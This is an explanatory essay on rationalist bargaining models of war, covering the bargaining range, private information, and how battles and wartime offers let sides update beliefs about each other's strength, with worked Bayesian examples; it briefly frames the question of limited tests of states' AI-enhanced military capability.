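# How fighting reveals military strength: bargaining during war and limited tests of AI capability

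## Why might two sides have to fight to learn who is stronger?

Political scientists and economists use mathematical models, called bargaining models of war, to study two sides that want the same thing, such as territory, a trade route or control of a government, and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it. In some of these models, the two sides fight and negotiate at the same time. Each battle and each rejected offer gives a side some evidence of its opponent's strength, and the war ends in a settlement once the two sides largely agree on how it would turn out. The models grew out of the study of ordinary wars, but they are also relevant to the newer question of whether a small clash, a cyber operation or an act of sabotage would show how much artificial intelligence adds to a rival's military strength.

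### The bargaining range

A war kills people and costs money, and it ends with a division of the disputed thing that the two sides could have agreed on beforehand without those losses. The theory starts from the puzzle of why they fight instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this puzzle the form political scientists now know. He accepts that leaders often judge a war to be worth fighting despite the losses, but argues that this judgement does not explain the war, because a leader who expects to gain from fighting would gain still more by getting the same result without it.

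Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share larger than p − a to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division between those two figures to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, two players dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each player at least $31.

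The width of the range is a + b, the amount that the war would destroy, and does not depend on p. If A grows stronger, the whole range moves in A's favour and A can expect better terms, but the range stays just as wide. An imbalance of power is therefore not by itself a reason for war. Thirty years after Fearon's article, Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, still treat war as a failure of bargaining.

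Fearon's argument that both sides should prefer some bargain to war rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, leaders do not like gambling with their states' survival. Third, the sides can divide the prize, or at least make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. The third looks doubtful for something like a throne, and a quarrel over which prince would rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon answers that most disputes have many parts, and that princes once bought and sold land freely, so he puts little weight on indivisible prizes as a cause of war. He takes two other obstacles more seriously. One is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war but nobody could hold one of them to it later, for instance after that side had grown stronger. The other is private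 information, meaning something relevant to the bargain that only one side knows.

### An example with a strong and a weak type

Disagreement about strength can eliminate the bargaining range. If each player in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey based a general account of war on such disagreements. He wrote, in a line that Fearon quotes, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength".

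Blainey attributed much of the disagreement to national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon asks how leaders who reason well could disagree. Two leaders with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one must have evidence the other lacks about weapons, war plans, the population's patience or what an ally will do. A US Army War College article, *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car*, compares this to haggling with a used-car dealer, who knows the car's true condition and the lowest price the firm will take.

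A secret of this kind can lead to war even when only one side is uninformed. The following example illustrates this with round numbers and is not a result from the literature. The prize is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The informed side knows whether it is strong or weak. It wins a full war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The uninformed side believes that its opponent is strong with probability q.

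| Type of the informed side | Chance that it wins a full war | Smallest share it accepts | Largest share the uninformed side would concede if it knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The bargaining range is 0.2 wide against either type of opponent, but the two ranges do not overlap. A strong opponent will accept no share smaller than 0.7, which is more than the uninformed side would knowingly concede to a weak one.

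The uninformed side makes one final offer, and war follows if the informed side refuses. If the uninformed side offers 0.7, both types accept and it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, a weak opponent accepts and it keeps 0.7, but a strong opponent refuses, and the war is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the uninformed side. The low offer therefore yields an average of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.7 − 0.6q, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below two thirds. No other offer is worth making. An offer between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a weak opponent more than it needs and is still refused by a strong one, an offer above 0.7 is more than either type needs, and an offer below 0.3 brings war with both.

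At q = 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.4 on average, while the safe offer is worth 0.3. Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains the uninformed side 0.4 if the opponent is weak and loses it 0.2 if the opponent is strong. The uninformed side is therefore right to make the low offer, even though it knows that doing so will lead to war half the time. Whether war occurs depends on the opponent's type. This fits the argument of *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that its onset is partly a matter of chance.

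The uninformed side is less willing to risk war when war costs more. If war cost each side 0.2, it would take the risk only when q was below one half, but if war cost each side 0.01, it would take the risk up to a q of about 0.95. Fearon proves something similar for an opponent whose cost of fighting is hidden. If the side making the demand has low enough costs of its own, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

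### Why the weak side's word is not enough

The informed side cannot reveal its strength just by stating it, because a weak opponent would claim to be strong as readily as a strong one. If the uninformed side believed the claim, it would raise its offer from 0.3 to 0.7, so a weak opponent would gain 0.4 by lying and lose nothing. Since both types would make the claim equally often, hearing it changes neither q nor the offer. Fearon proves this for a more general game with one final demand. If talking does not itself affect payoffs, and the side making the demand does not choose at random, then its demand and the risk of war are the same as if nobody had spoken. In the proof the secret is the opponent's cost of fighting, though he applies the reasoning to hidden strength as well.

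Weak sides exaggerate their strength to get better terms, while a side that is stronger than it looks can have a reason to keep quiet. Fearon's example of the latter is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew better than most foreigners how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have looked closely at the case think the Japanese government would have compromised if the Russians had. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality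 of Japanese troops, and an explanation detailed enough to change their minds might have given away the plan of attack on which Japan's chances depended.

A side can also back its words with actions, such as mobilising troops, building weapons, signing an alliance, stationing forces abroad or staking its leaders' standing at home. These actions, known as costly signals, are informative only if a weaker or less willing side would hesitate to copy them. Acts that bring war closer meet that condition well, so costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation, as Fearon notes, and they may increase it. War itself can also serve as a signal. A rising state may seek a fight to show that it is more powerful than others realise, and a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it has kept more of its strength than they believe.

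Fearon gives a reason to be cautious about how often secrets about strength matter. If they often did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take an opponent's stubbornness as a sign that their own side is less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suggested that the difficulty of judging a complicated war might explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. But his observation is about crises before a war, and it doesn't show whether leaders learn about strength once battles have begun.

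### Capability and resolve

Fearon did find that leaders in crises very often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. Capability is how likely a side is to win battles or a whole war, while resolve is how much it is willing to sacrifice for what is in dispute. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change minds in Berlin. German leaders were unsure what Russia would fight for. Fearon uses such cases to argue, against Blainey, that two sides can agree completely about relative strength and still go to war because one has misjudged the other's resolve.

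With a single final offer, hidden resolve produces the same risk of war as hidden capability. Suppose in the example that everybody agrees the informed side would win with probability 0.8, but only the informed side knows whether war would cost it 0.1 or 0.5. As before, it accepts 0.7 or more if the cost is 0.1, and 0.3 or more if the cost is 0.5. The uninformed side therefore faces the same choice between a safe 0.3 and a gamble worth 0.7 − 0.6q.

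Uncertainty about resolve still differs from uncertainty about capability in a way that matters once fighting starts. When resolve is the secret, war is worth 0.1 to the uninformed side whichever opponent it faces. It would concede up to 0.9 to either, so any share for the opponent between 0.7 and 0.9 suits both sides in both cases. When capability is the secret, no such share exists, because the uninformed side's own prospects in a war depend on the opponent's capability, which it does not know. A battle gives fairly direct evidence of capability but much less of resolve, which shows mainly in a side's willingness to keep accepting losses.

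### From a single gamble to a series of battles

Suppose the uninformed side in the example offers 0.3 and the informed side refuses. Only a strong type would refuse, so the uninformed side now knows its opponent is strong, and both sides would do better if the informed side received 0.8 than if they fought. They fight anyway because the rules made the offer final. War in this example is a costly lottery, a single gamble that ends all bargaining. Real governments can usually make another offer. But if a better offer may follow, a weak side also has a reason to refuse, so a refusal is weaker evidence of strength.

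Fey and Ramsay raise a related difficulty for Blainey. They consider situations in which war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both can see it coming. Rational leaders in that position never fight out of mutual optimism alone. Roughly, an opponent's readiness to fight suggests it has grounds for confidence, and a careful leader would take that into account before going ahead. The example avoids this objection only because the uninformed side cannot reconsider after making its offer.

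The alternative, developed over more than thirty years, is to model war as a costly series of battles during which bargaining continues. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is bargaining power. A side gets concessions more through the damage it could still do than through the damage it has done, so a limited war is already a kind of negotiation. Blainey, as summarized by Kirkus Reviews (1973), held that war is a dispute about the measurement of power, and that peace comes when the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength.

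Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, argued that a war continues unless each side believes a settlement would leave it better off. This means that a reduction in hostilities can prolong a war. A likely reason is that it lowers the costs of fighting, which narrows the bargaining range. With costs of 0.1 each, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 1.2 before the range disappears. If the costs are halved, the limit falls to 1.1, so a smaller disagreement is enough to keep them fighting.

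*Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000) makes the general argument for the costly process. Nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, not because they can no longer fight. Explaining a war therefore means explaining why the sides had to fight before they could agree, and a model in which war ends bargaining cannot do that. Graduate students' notes on the article, archived as Wikisum's *Wagner*, quote his complaint about the costly lottery. The lottery may represent a fight to the finish, which has little to do with historical wars, or it may represent what leaders expect from a war that will end in negotiation, in which case it leaves out where those expectations come from.

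Wagner's answer builds on the distinction that Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, drew between absolute war, which aims to disarm the enemy, and the more limited wars that states mostly fight. Each side's expectations about a fight to the finish determine the terms it will accept without one. If both sides knew the odds, the threatened side would concede what it had to and there would be no war. But each side has only its own hypothesis about the odds. Limited fighting is "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about how a fight to the finish would end. In the two-type example, those hypotheses are 0.8 and 0.4. A weak side can claim to be strong without giving anything up, and it can turn down an offer to look strong, but it cannot choose to win battles as often as a strong side would. The results of battles can therefore change q even when its claims cannot.

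## How much does one battle reveal?

How much a battle changes the uninformed side's belief depends on how differently the possible types of opponent would perform in it. If strong and weak opponents would win equally often, the result is no evidence of strength. If a strong opponent would nearly always win and a weak one hardly ever would, one battle is almost enough to tell them apart. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief after new evidence, gives the exact change in belief.

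### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

In words, the new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief times the probability that the evidence would have appeared if the hypothesis were true. Let q be the belief that the opponent is strong rather than moderate. Suppose a battle ends in a result that had probability s against a strong opponent and m against a moderate one. The new belief is then

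q′ = qs / (qs + (1 − q)m).

Slantchev (2006), correcting his article *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), gives a numerical example. The uninformed side doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or moderate, and initially assigns a probability of 0.10 to strong. It would win a battle with probability 0.15 against a strong opponent and 0.75 against a moderate one. Winning lowers its estimate that the opponent is strong to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.675), or 0.0217, while losing raises it to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.225), or 0.2742.

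The calculation is easier with odds. A belief of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9 that the opponent is strong. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result against a strong opponent divided by its probability against a moderate one. The ratio is 0.85/0.25 = 3.4 for a defeat and 0.15/0.75 = 0.2 for a victory. Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, a victory and a defeat leave the belief at about 0.07 whichever comes first. Two defeats in a row raise the belief from 0.10 to 0.56, and a third raises it to 0.81.

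Defeat changes the uninformed side's belief more than victory does because that side expects to win. Before the battle, it puts its chance of victory at 0.69. The two possible new beliefs, weighted by their chances, average exactly 0.10, which is the belief it started with. Under Bayes' rule this is true of any evidence, because a side that expected a battle to raise or lower its belief on average should already have changed that belief.

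A battle can also leave a side less certain than before. In an example from *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), a country believes with probability 0.75 that its opponent is weak. It would win a battle with probability 0.8 against a weak opponent and 0.6 against a strong one. A defeat lowers its belief that the opponent is weak to 0.6, which is closer to an even guess. Fey measures uncertainty by the variance of the belief, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the opponent is weak. The defeat raises this variance from 0.1875 to 0.24. Further defeats make the country increasingly confident that its opponent is strong, but the variance falls below its starting level only after four straight defeats, including the first. Averaged over victory and defeat, one battle reduces the variance only slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.18.

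The uninformed side may also be considering a range of possible strengths instead of just two. In Fey's main model, it starts out believing that every chance of winning between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One victory then raises its estimate of its chance from 1/2 to 2/3, and one defeat lowers it to 1/3. Even after four victories in five battles, there would still be a probability of about 11 percent that it is the weaker side, with less than an even chance of winning each battle.

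A side can also get evidence from espionage, training exercises and battles fought by others. Fey mentions the military observers European countries sent to the American Civil War, and the 1982 air battles over Lebanon, which people took as a comparison of American and Soviet aircraft. The same rule applies to all of this evidence, but the likelihood ratio is harder to judge when somebody else did the fighting.

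### War as a random walk over forts

Slantchev and others connect single battles with the outcome of a war by modelling war as a random walk, a process that moves one step forwards or backwards by chance at each turn. In Slantchev's version, the two sides contest a fixed number of military objectives, or forts. They fight one battle in each period, and the winner takes one fort from the loser. A side that holds every fort wins the war and the whole prize, but the sides can settle before then.

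A battle in this model gives the uninformed side evidence about its opponent. It also moves the front line, which would change what each side could expect from fighting on even if neither had anything to learn. In Slantchev's numerical example, there are ten forts and the prize is worth 1. If the uninformed side already knows that its opponent is strong, it can get 0.32 by making an offer when it holds six forts, and 0.37 when it holds seven. Both sides therefore have a reason to seek a victory just before talks, whatever it reveals.

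Moving the front line is not in itself a reason to fight, however. Slantchev proves that if both sides know the chance of winning each battle, they settle at once, on terms that reflect the current military position. In an earlier random-walk model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, both sides preferred to fight in some positions. Slantchev attributes this difference to Smith's assumption that the sides value the military position for its own sake.

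The position of the front also reflects only part of the evidence. Suppose the uninformed side in Slantchev's example wins five battles and loses five. The front is back where it started, but that side's belief that its opponent is strong has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.016, because a strong opponent would very rarely lose five battles out of ten, while a moderate one would do so a little more often.

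Slantchev's model keeps the chance of winning a battle constant throughout the war, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Early failure can strengthen the will to fight, as it did in Britain after Dunkirk in May 1940 but not in France a month later. Fey considers a variant in which losing a battle also makes a side less likely to win the war. A defeat then lowers a side's estimate of its chances both because the side learns that it was probably weaker than it thought and because the defeat has weakened it. If strength changes during the war, old battles also become less reliable evidence about the next one.

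### How many battles does it take?

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm measures how much a typical battle reveals. In Slantchev's example, suppose the opponent is in fact moderate. The uninformed side then wins three battles in four. Each victory adds 1.61 to the log odds that the opponent is moderate, and each defeat subtracts 1.22, so the average gain per battle is 0.75 × 1.61 − 0.25 × 1.22, or about 0.90. Moving from even odds to odds of 19 to 1, which is 95 percent confidence, requires a total gain of 2.94. This takes between three and four battles, and the answer is similar if the opponent is strong.

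The table repeats the calculation for types that are harder to tell apart. The figures are simple arithmetic and not results from the literature.

| Chance of winning a battle against the two types | Average gain per battle | Battles needed to go from even odds to 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.65 or 0.35 | 0.19 | about 16 |
| 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.08 | about 36 |
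| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.02 | about 150 |

Halving the gap between the two chances roughly quadruples the number of battles needed. In the last row, a victory multiplies the odds by only 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so the uninformed side needs about 15 more victories than defeats before it can be 95 percent confident. Even against the weaker type, it wins on average only one more battle than it loses in every ten.

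Small advantages in battle add up over a war. With ten forts divided equally at the start, a side that wins 55 percent of battles wins 73 percent of wars fought to the finish, while a side that wins 45 percent of battles wins only 27 percent, so the two should accept very different terms. Yet such a war would last only about 23 battles on average, far too few for either side to be confident about which was stronger. The winner would have won just five more battles than it lost, so if the odds that it was the stronger side started out even, total victory would raise them only to about 2.7 to 1.

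In the first row of the table, by contrast, a fight to the finish would last between seven and ten battles on average, so the uninformed side would usually know its opponent's type well before the end. The theory that fighting makes the two sides' estimates converge works best in wars like this, where the possible types perform very differently in battle.

### Survival as evidence

An opponent can also show strength by not collapsing. In a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, two sides can fight each time one of them rejects an offer, and every round of fighting carries a fixed risk that one side collapses. The model has no front line, so the uninformed side learns from the fighting only by seeing that its opponent has not collapsed.

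If a sturdy opponent has a 0.05 chance of collapsing in each round and a fragile one has a 0.20 chance, the sturdy type is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely to survive a round. The odds that an opponent is sturdy therefore grow by this factor with each round it survives. After five rounds they are about 2.4 times what they were, enough to raise the probability that it is sturdy from 0.50 to 0.70. If survival is the only evidence, going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes 18 rounds. A fragile opponent has only about a 2 percent chance of lasting that long.

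As Slantchev points out, the uninformed side in Powell's model cannot become more optimistic as time passes. A collapse would suggest that the opponent was fragile, but it would also end the war, leaving no chance to bargain with that knowledge. In the random-walk model, the uninformed side can become more optimistic, because winning a battle is good news that leaves the opponent still able to negotiate.

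### Hard to fake, easy to misread

Wagner's argument that limited fighting works as an experiment depends on the results being hard to fake. In Slantchev's example, a moderate opponent can make the same demands as a strong one, but it has less than a 2 percent chance of beating the uninformed side three times in a row, compared with 61 percent for a strong opponent. Slantchev agrees on this point, describing the battlefield as a source of information that the opponent cannot manipulate, and he expects a weak side's poor performance to reveal its weakness eventually. Fighting mainly guards against exaggeration, since a strong side can still hide its strength by holding back its best forces.

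But Slantchev thinks Wagner may have overstated the role of battles in revealing strength. One reason is that offers and refusals made during a war can also reveal it, sometimes more precisely than fighting does. In his model, battles alone can make a type of opponent very improbable but never rule it out, as a refusal sometimes can. His other reason is the fog of war, the confusion that makes military events hard to interpret even for participants. He cites earlier work on how widely estimates of performance in the same fighting can differ.

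Suppose, in the earlier example, that the uninformed side misjudges the winner of one battle in five. It then sees victories 65 percent of the time against a moderate opponent, rather than 75 percent, and 29 percent of the time against a strong one, rather than 15 percent. It now needs about 11 battles to reach 95 percent confidence, around three times as many as before. If the true chances of victory were 55 and 45 percent, it would need about 400 battles instead of 150. Random errors like these slow learning but don't stop it, provided the side knows how often it makes them, whereas a side that always explains away its defeats may not learn at all.

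### When the two sides start from different beliefs

In the models so far, one side knows something that the other does not. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) instead attribute disagreement to different priors, meaning different beliefs before any evidence arrives. They combine bargaining with a random-walk model of war. Two governments might watch the same new weapon being used in a foreign war and draw different conclusions because they have different theories of how wars work. Neither has private information, and each knows that the other disagrees.

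Battles can still bring such beliefs together. Suppose that A's chance of winning a battle is either 0.75 or 0.15. A is 90 percent sure that it is 0.75, while B is 90 percent sure that it is 0.15. Each victory for A multiplies both sides' odds on the higher figure by five. After one victory, A is 98 percent sure of the higher figure and B is 36 percent sure. After three victories, A is more than 99 percent sure and B is 93 percent sure. Their odds still differ by a factor of 81, but the two sides now agree for practical purposes.

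Smith and Stam find that a new dispute is less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. If fighting breaks out again, it tends to be shorter if the previous war was longer and costlier. This fits the arithmetic above, since a long war leaves both sides with more shared evidence and less to disagree about.

Most game theorists instead assume a common prior, meaning that both sides start with the same belief, as Fearon did in tracing disagreement to differences in evidence. Fey and Ramsay defend that approach in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005). They object that assuming different priors leaves out the most important thing, which is why the priors differ. If two leaders disagree because of their education, culture or experience, they argue, then the leaders have different information, and a model with a common prior can represent that. If the cause is something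 else, Smith and Stam need to say what it is. Otherwise, Fey and Ramsay argue, the explanation is close to the claim that "nations fight wars because they like to".

They also show that two sides with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same news. In one of their examples, both sides start out believing that the world is equally likely to be in any of six states, and A would win a war only in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. From private information, A knows that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A had already ruled out state 3, so its estimate stays at one third, but B's estimate of A's chance rises to one half.

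The example answers the complaint that common priors are too rigid, but it does not show that Smith and Stam could have done without their assumption of different priors. Fey and Ramsay doubt that any fighting would remain in Smith and Stam's model if the sides had a common prior, because rational sides with a common prior do not fight out of mutual optimism alone. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that their approach is useful for their own question of how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of how disagreement ends, but it does not explain how the disagreement began.

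Whether B is hiding its strength or merely has a different theory of war makes little difference to what a battle reveals, because the likelihood ratio is the same in both cases. The distinction matters more for what the sides can learn from each other's offers. If B is hiding its strength, A may learn something new when B refuses a generous offer. If B merely has a different theory, A already knows about B's optimism and thinks it is mistaken, so the refusal gives A no reason to change its mind.

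## How do offers made during a war separate the strong from the weak?

An opponent that hides its strength still gives evidence of it through its results in battle and its answers to offers. A side that expects to do badly in a long war has more reason to accept a modest offer than a side that expects to win. A side unsure of its opponent's strength can therefore offer terms that a weak opponent will accept and a strong one will refuse, which economists call screening. The opponent can also try to show its strength by making a sacrifice or a demand of its own, which is called signalling. If weak and strong opponents behave alike, which is called pooling, their behaviour reveals nothing about their strength, and only the fighting can change the other side's belief.

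Three models from the early 2000s work through these possibilities, and in each, only one side knows something the other doesn't. They are Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's, in *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace* (2002); Robert Powell's, in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), where either side may collapse during the fighting; and Slantchev's model of a war over forts.

| Model | Who makes offers | The secret | What follows a refusal | How the war ends without a deal |
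|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filson and Werner, 2002 | The uninformed side | Chance of winning a battle, with two types | A battle that uses up resources | One side runs out of resources, after at most two battles |
| Powell, 2004 | The uninformed side | Strength or cost of fighting | A round of fighting | One side collapses |
| Slantchev, 2003 | Both sides in turn | Chance of winning a battle, with three types | A battle for one fort | One side holds every fort |

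Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) note that in Filson and Werner's model and in Slantchev's, a new offer can follow in the second period if neither side collapsed in the first. Slantchev acknowledges that models of this type also usually assume that a settlement will hold once made.

### Two types and at most two battles

In Filson and Werner's 2002 model, an attacker makes demands on a defender without knowing how likely the defender is to win a battle. Each state has limited resources, which are valuable in themselves and allow it to keep fighting. Every battle uses some of them up, and a state whose resources fall below a certain level loses the war. Filson and Werner solve a version in which resources are so scarce that the war can last at most two battles.

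An example with invented numbers shows how the prospect of a second offer changes the first one. Suppose the attacker can lose one battle and still fight a second, so the defender must win both to win the war. A strong defender wins each battle with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.4. The prize is worth 1, each battle reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the attacker believes with probability 0.6 that the defender is strong.

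If the defender wins the first battle, one battle remains. Fighting it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to a strong defender and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to a weak one. The attacker would then offer 0.8 rather than 0.3, because the higher offer is better whenever the attacker's belief that the defender is strong is above 0.71. Losing the first battle would have raised that belief to 0.77 even if both types had refused the first offer.

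A weak defender can foresee this. If it refuses the first offer, it has a 0.4 chance of winning the battle and then receiving 0.8, so refusing is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.22. The attacker has to offer that much for a weak defender to accept. If no second offer were possible, 0.02 would be enough, because a weak defender expects little from a fight to the finish. A strong defender gets 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 by refusing, so it turns down 0.22.

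The attacker can offer 0.62 at the start, which both types accept, and keep 0.38. Or it can offer 0.22, which only a weak defender accepts, and keep 0.78. A strong defender refuses and fights a battle that the attacker probably loses, so the attacker's average payoff against a strong defender is only 0.18. The defender is weak with probability 0.4, so the low offer is worth 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.42 on average. This is more than 0.38, so the attacker makes the low offer. If a strong defender wins the battle, the two sides settle on 0.8.

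Filson and Werner's model explains this kind of war. According to Slantchev's summary, they find that war can begin when the attacker underestimates the defender, who then fights to show that it does not have to concede so much. In the example, the attacker learns almost nothing from the fighting itself, because the defender's refusal has already shown that it is strong. The refusal shows this only because refusing means having to fight, since otherwise a weak defender would refuse too.

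Filson and Werner (2004), in *Bargaining and Fighting*, used a bargaining model to explain why democracies tend to win the wars they start and to fight shorter wars, but become less likely to win as a war drags on. The setting of that model was simple, so Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, used computation to study more complicated cases and find out when wars last. They report that the initial distribution of resources and benefits, the two sides' beliefs and the type of regime affect whether a war starts, how soon it ends and on what terms.

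### Rising offers

Powell's model allows more than two battles. The uninformed side can make another offer after each refusal, as long as neither side has collapsed. It starts low and raises its offer each time, like a house buyer who doesn't know the lowest price the owner would take. Stronger types hold out longer and settle on better terms than weaker ones (Propositions 1 and 2).

Weaker types settle sooner because waiting is more dangerous for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the uninformed side offers 0.50 now and will offer 0.65 after another round of fighting. A round lowers the informed side's payoff by 0.02, and that side gets nothing if it collapses. For simplicity, only the informed side can collapse.

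| Type of the informed side | Chance of collapse in a round | Value of waiting for 0.65 | Answer to an offer of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.30 | 0.44 | Accept |
| Middling | 0.15 | 0.53 | Refuse |
| Sturdy | 0.05 | 0.60 | Refuse |

All three types see the same two offers, and a fragile opponent prefers 0.50 now to a risky wait for 0.65. The uninformed side can tell the types apart without trusting its opponent's claims, as long as its offers leave a fragile opponent worse off if it imitates a sturdy one.

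The uninformed side now learns from both the refusal and the fighting. Suppose it starts out believing that its opponent is fragile with probability 0.5, middling with probability 0.3 and sturdy with probability 0.2. When the opponent refuses an offer of 0.50, the uninformed side rules out the fragile type, and the probability that its opponent is sturdy doubles to 0.40. If the opponent then survives the round of fighting, its survival raises that probability only to 0.43, by Bayes' rule. If all three types would have refused the offer, survival would have been the only evidence, and the probability would have risen from 0.20 to 0.24.

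If a side's secret is its cost of fighting, all types are equally likely to survive a round, so the uninformed side learns only from refusals. The offers still rise, because a side with a high cost of fighting is more willing to accept a low offer than a side with a low cost. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) uses a similar model for a government and a rebel group, although the parties could also be two states, or a union and a firm. One side makes the offers. If the other refuses, they fight, and either one side wins or they reach a stalemate and the first side makes another offer.

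A war like this gets worse for the uninformed side the longer it lasts, because that side has to concede more after each refusal and has already suffered losses in the fighting. Slantchev's model produces the same pattern, which he treats as a prediction that historians could check. He adds that the worse-informed side will often be the one that started the war, since starting a war takes optimism.

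### Both sides make offers

In Filson and Werner's model and in Powell's, the informed side can only accept or refuse offers. In Slantchev's, the two sides take turns making offers. After each refusal they fight a battle for one fort, and then the side that refused makes the next offer. The uninformed side can still screen, but the informed side can now also signal its strength through its demands.

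The informed side in Slantchev's model may be weak, moderate or strong. A weak or moderate side would accept any offer that a strong one would, because it expects less from fighting on. If the informed side refuses an offer meant for the weak type, it must therefore be moderate or strong.

The two sides' patience matters a great deal in this model. A discount factor measures patience. If it is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth nine tenths of the same benefit now. A side with a discount factor close to 1 will wait a long time for better terms, while a side with a low one will accept worse terms today.

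Slantchev's main result in the 2003 article, Proposition 2, applies when the sides are patient. The uninformed side opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. If the opponent refuses, they fight a battle, and then the opponent makes a demand. A moderate opponent demands terms that the uninformed side accepts. A strong opponent demands so much that the uninformed side is sure to refuse, which economists call a non-serious offer. The strong opponent fights another battle to show that it is not moderate. The uninformed side then offers the terms that an opponent known to be strong would get at the current military position, and the war ends. Each type reveals itself after at most two battles, unless one side wins outright first.

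Bargaining and fighting can give opposite evidence about an opponent's strength. In one of Slantchev's later examples, the uninformed side starts by believing that its opponent is weak with probability 0.60, moderate with probability 0.36 and strong with probability 0.04. A refusal rules out the weak type and raises the probability of the strong type to 0.10. If the uninformed side then wins the battle, that probability falls to 0.02, which is lower than it was at the start. The weak type remains ruled out, however many battles the opponent loses.

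Slantchev draws several further predictions from the model. Wars should last longer when the possible types differ more in strength, because a strong opponent gains more from proving itself and the uninformed side gains more from finding out. If all types are about equally strong, the two sides settle at once or after a short delay. Early victories can prolong a war by making the uninformed side too slow to improve its offers, while early defeats should shorten it. A strong state may refuse to settle just after losing a battle but be willing to after winning one, because the military position affects the terms.

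In Slantchev's model, patience lengthens wars because sides that care about the future are more willing to hold out for a better settlement. Political scientists often expect such sides to cooperate more easily, since each has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Slantchev concludes that stable governments should be harder to settle with, and he connects this with the observation that the leaders who end a war are often not the ones who began it, especially on the losing side.

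### The principle of convergence

Slantchev's general conclusion, the principle of convergence, is that "warfare ceases to be useful when it loses its informational content". He says this happens when the two sides have learned enough from bargaining and battle to agree on the relative likelihood of different outcomes. They can then settle on terms that reflect those likelihoods and the current military position.

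Under Slantchev's principle, two sides can stop fighting while either could still win, provided they agree on the odds. If both think that A would win a fight to the finish six times in ten, neither can expect another battle to change the other's mind, and more fighting would only add to their losses. Some earlier writers thought instead that a war could end only once there was a clear military trend and both sides accepted where it was leading.

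If a war can end in a settlement long before either side wins, a state can benefit from fighting without expecting to win. Slantchev argues that a state can reasonably start a war it would lose in the long run, as long as its opponent somewhat overestimates its strength. By fighting for a while, it can get better terms than it would if the opponent knew its actual strength. He uses this to explain why weak states sometimes attack much stronger ones, and argues that the old puzzle of how both sides could be optimistic about victory matters less than theorists had thought.

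Slantchev points out that Filson and Werner could not have reached this conclusion because their model has only two types of defender, a weak one that accepts the first offer and a strong one that refuses it. A type of intermediate strength benefits most from fighting a little and then settling, because it can distinguish itself from the weak while the uninformed side still suspects that it may be strong.

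The principle also covers wars that end in total defeat. Wagner distinguished fighting that tests strength from fighting that aims to disarm the enemy. Slantchev argues that a total war is usually a limited one that went on too long. Neither side sets out to fight to the finish, but if the two start far apart, one may lose its last fort before they agree. He gives the Second World War as an example, though he notes the western Allies' fear that anything short of unconditional surrender might split their alliance with the Soviet Union.

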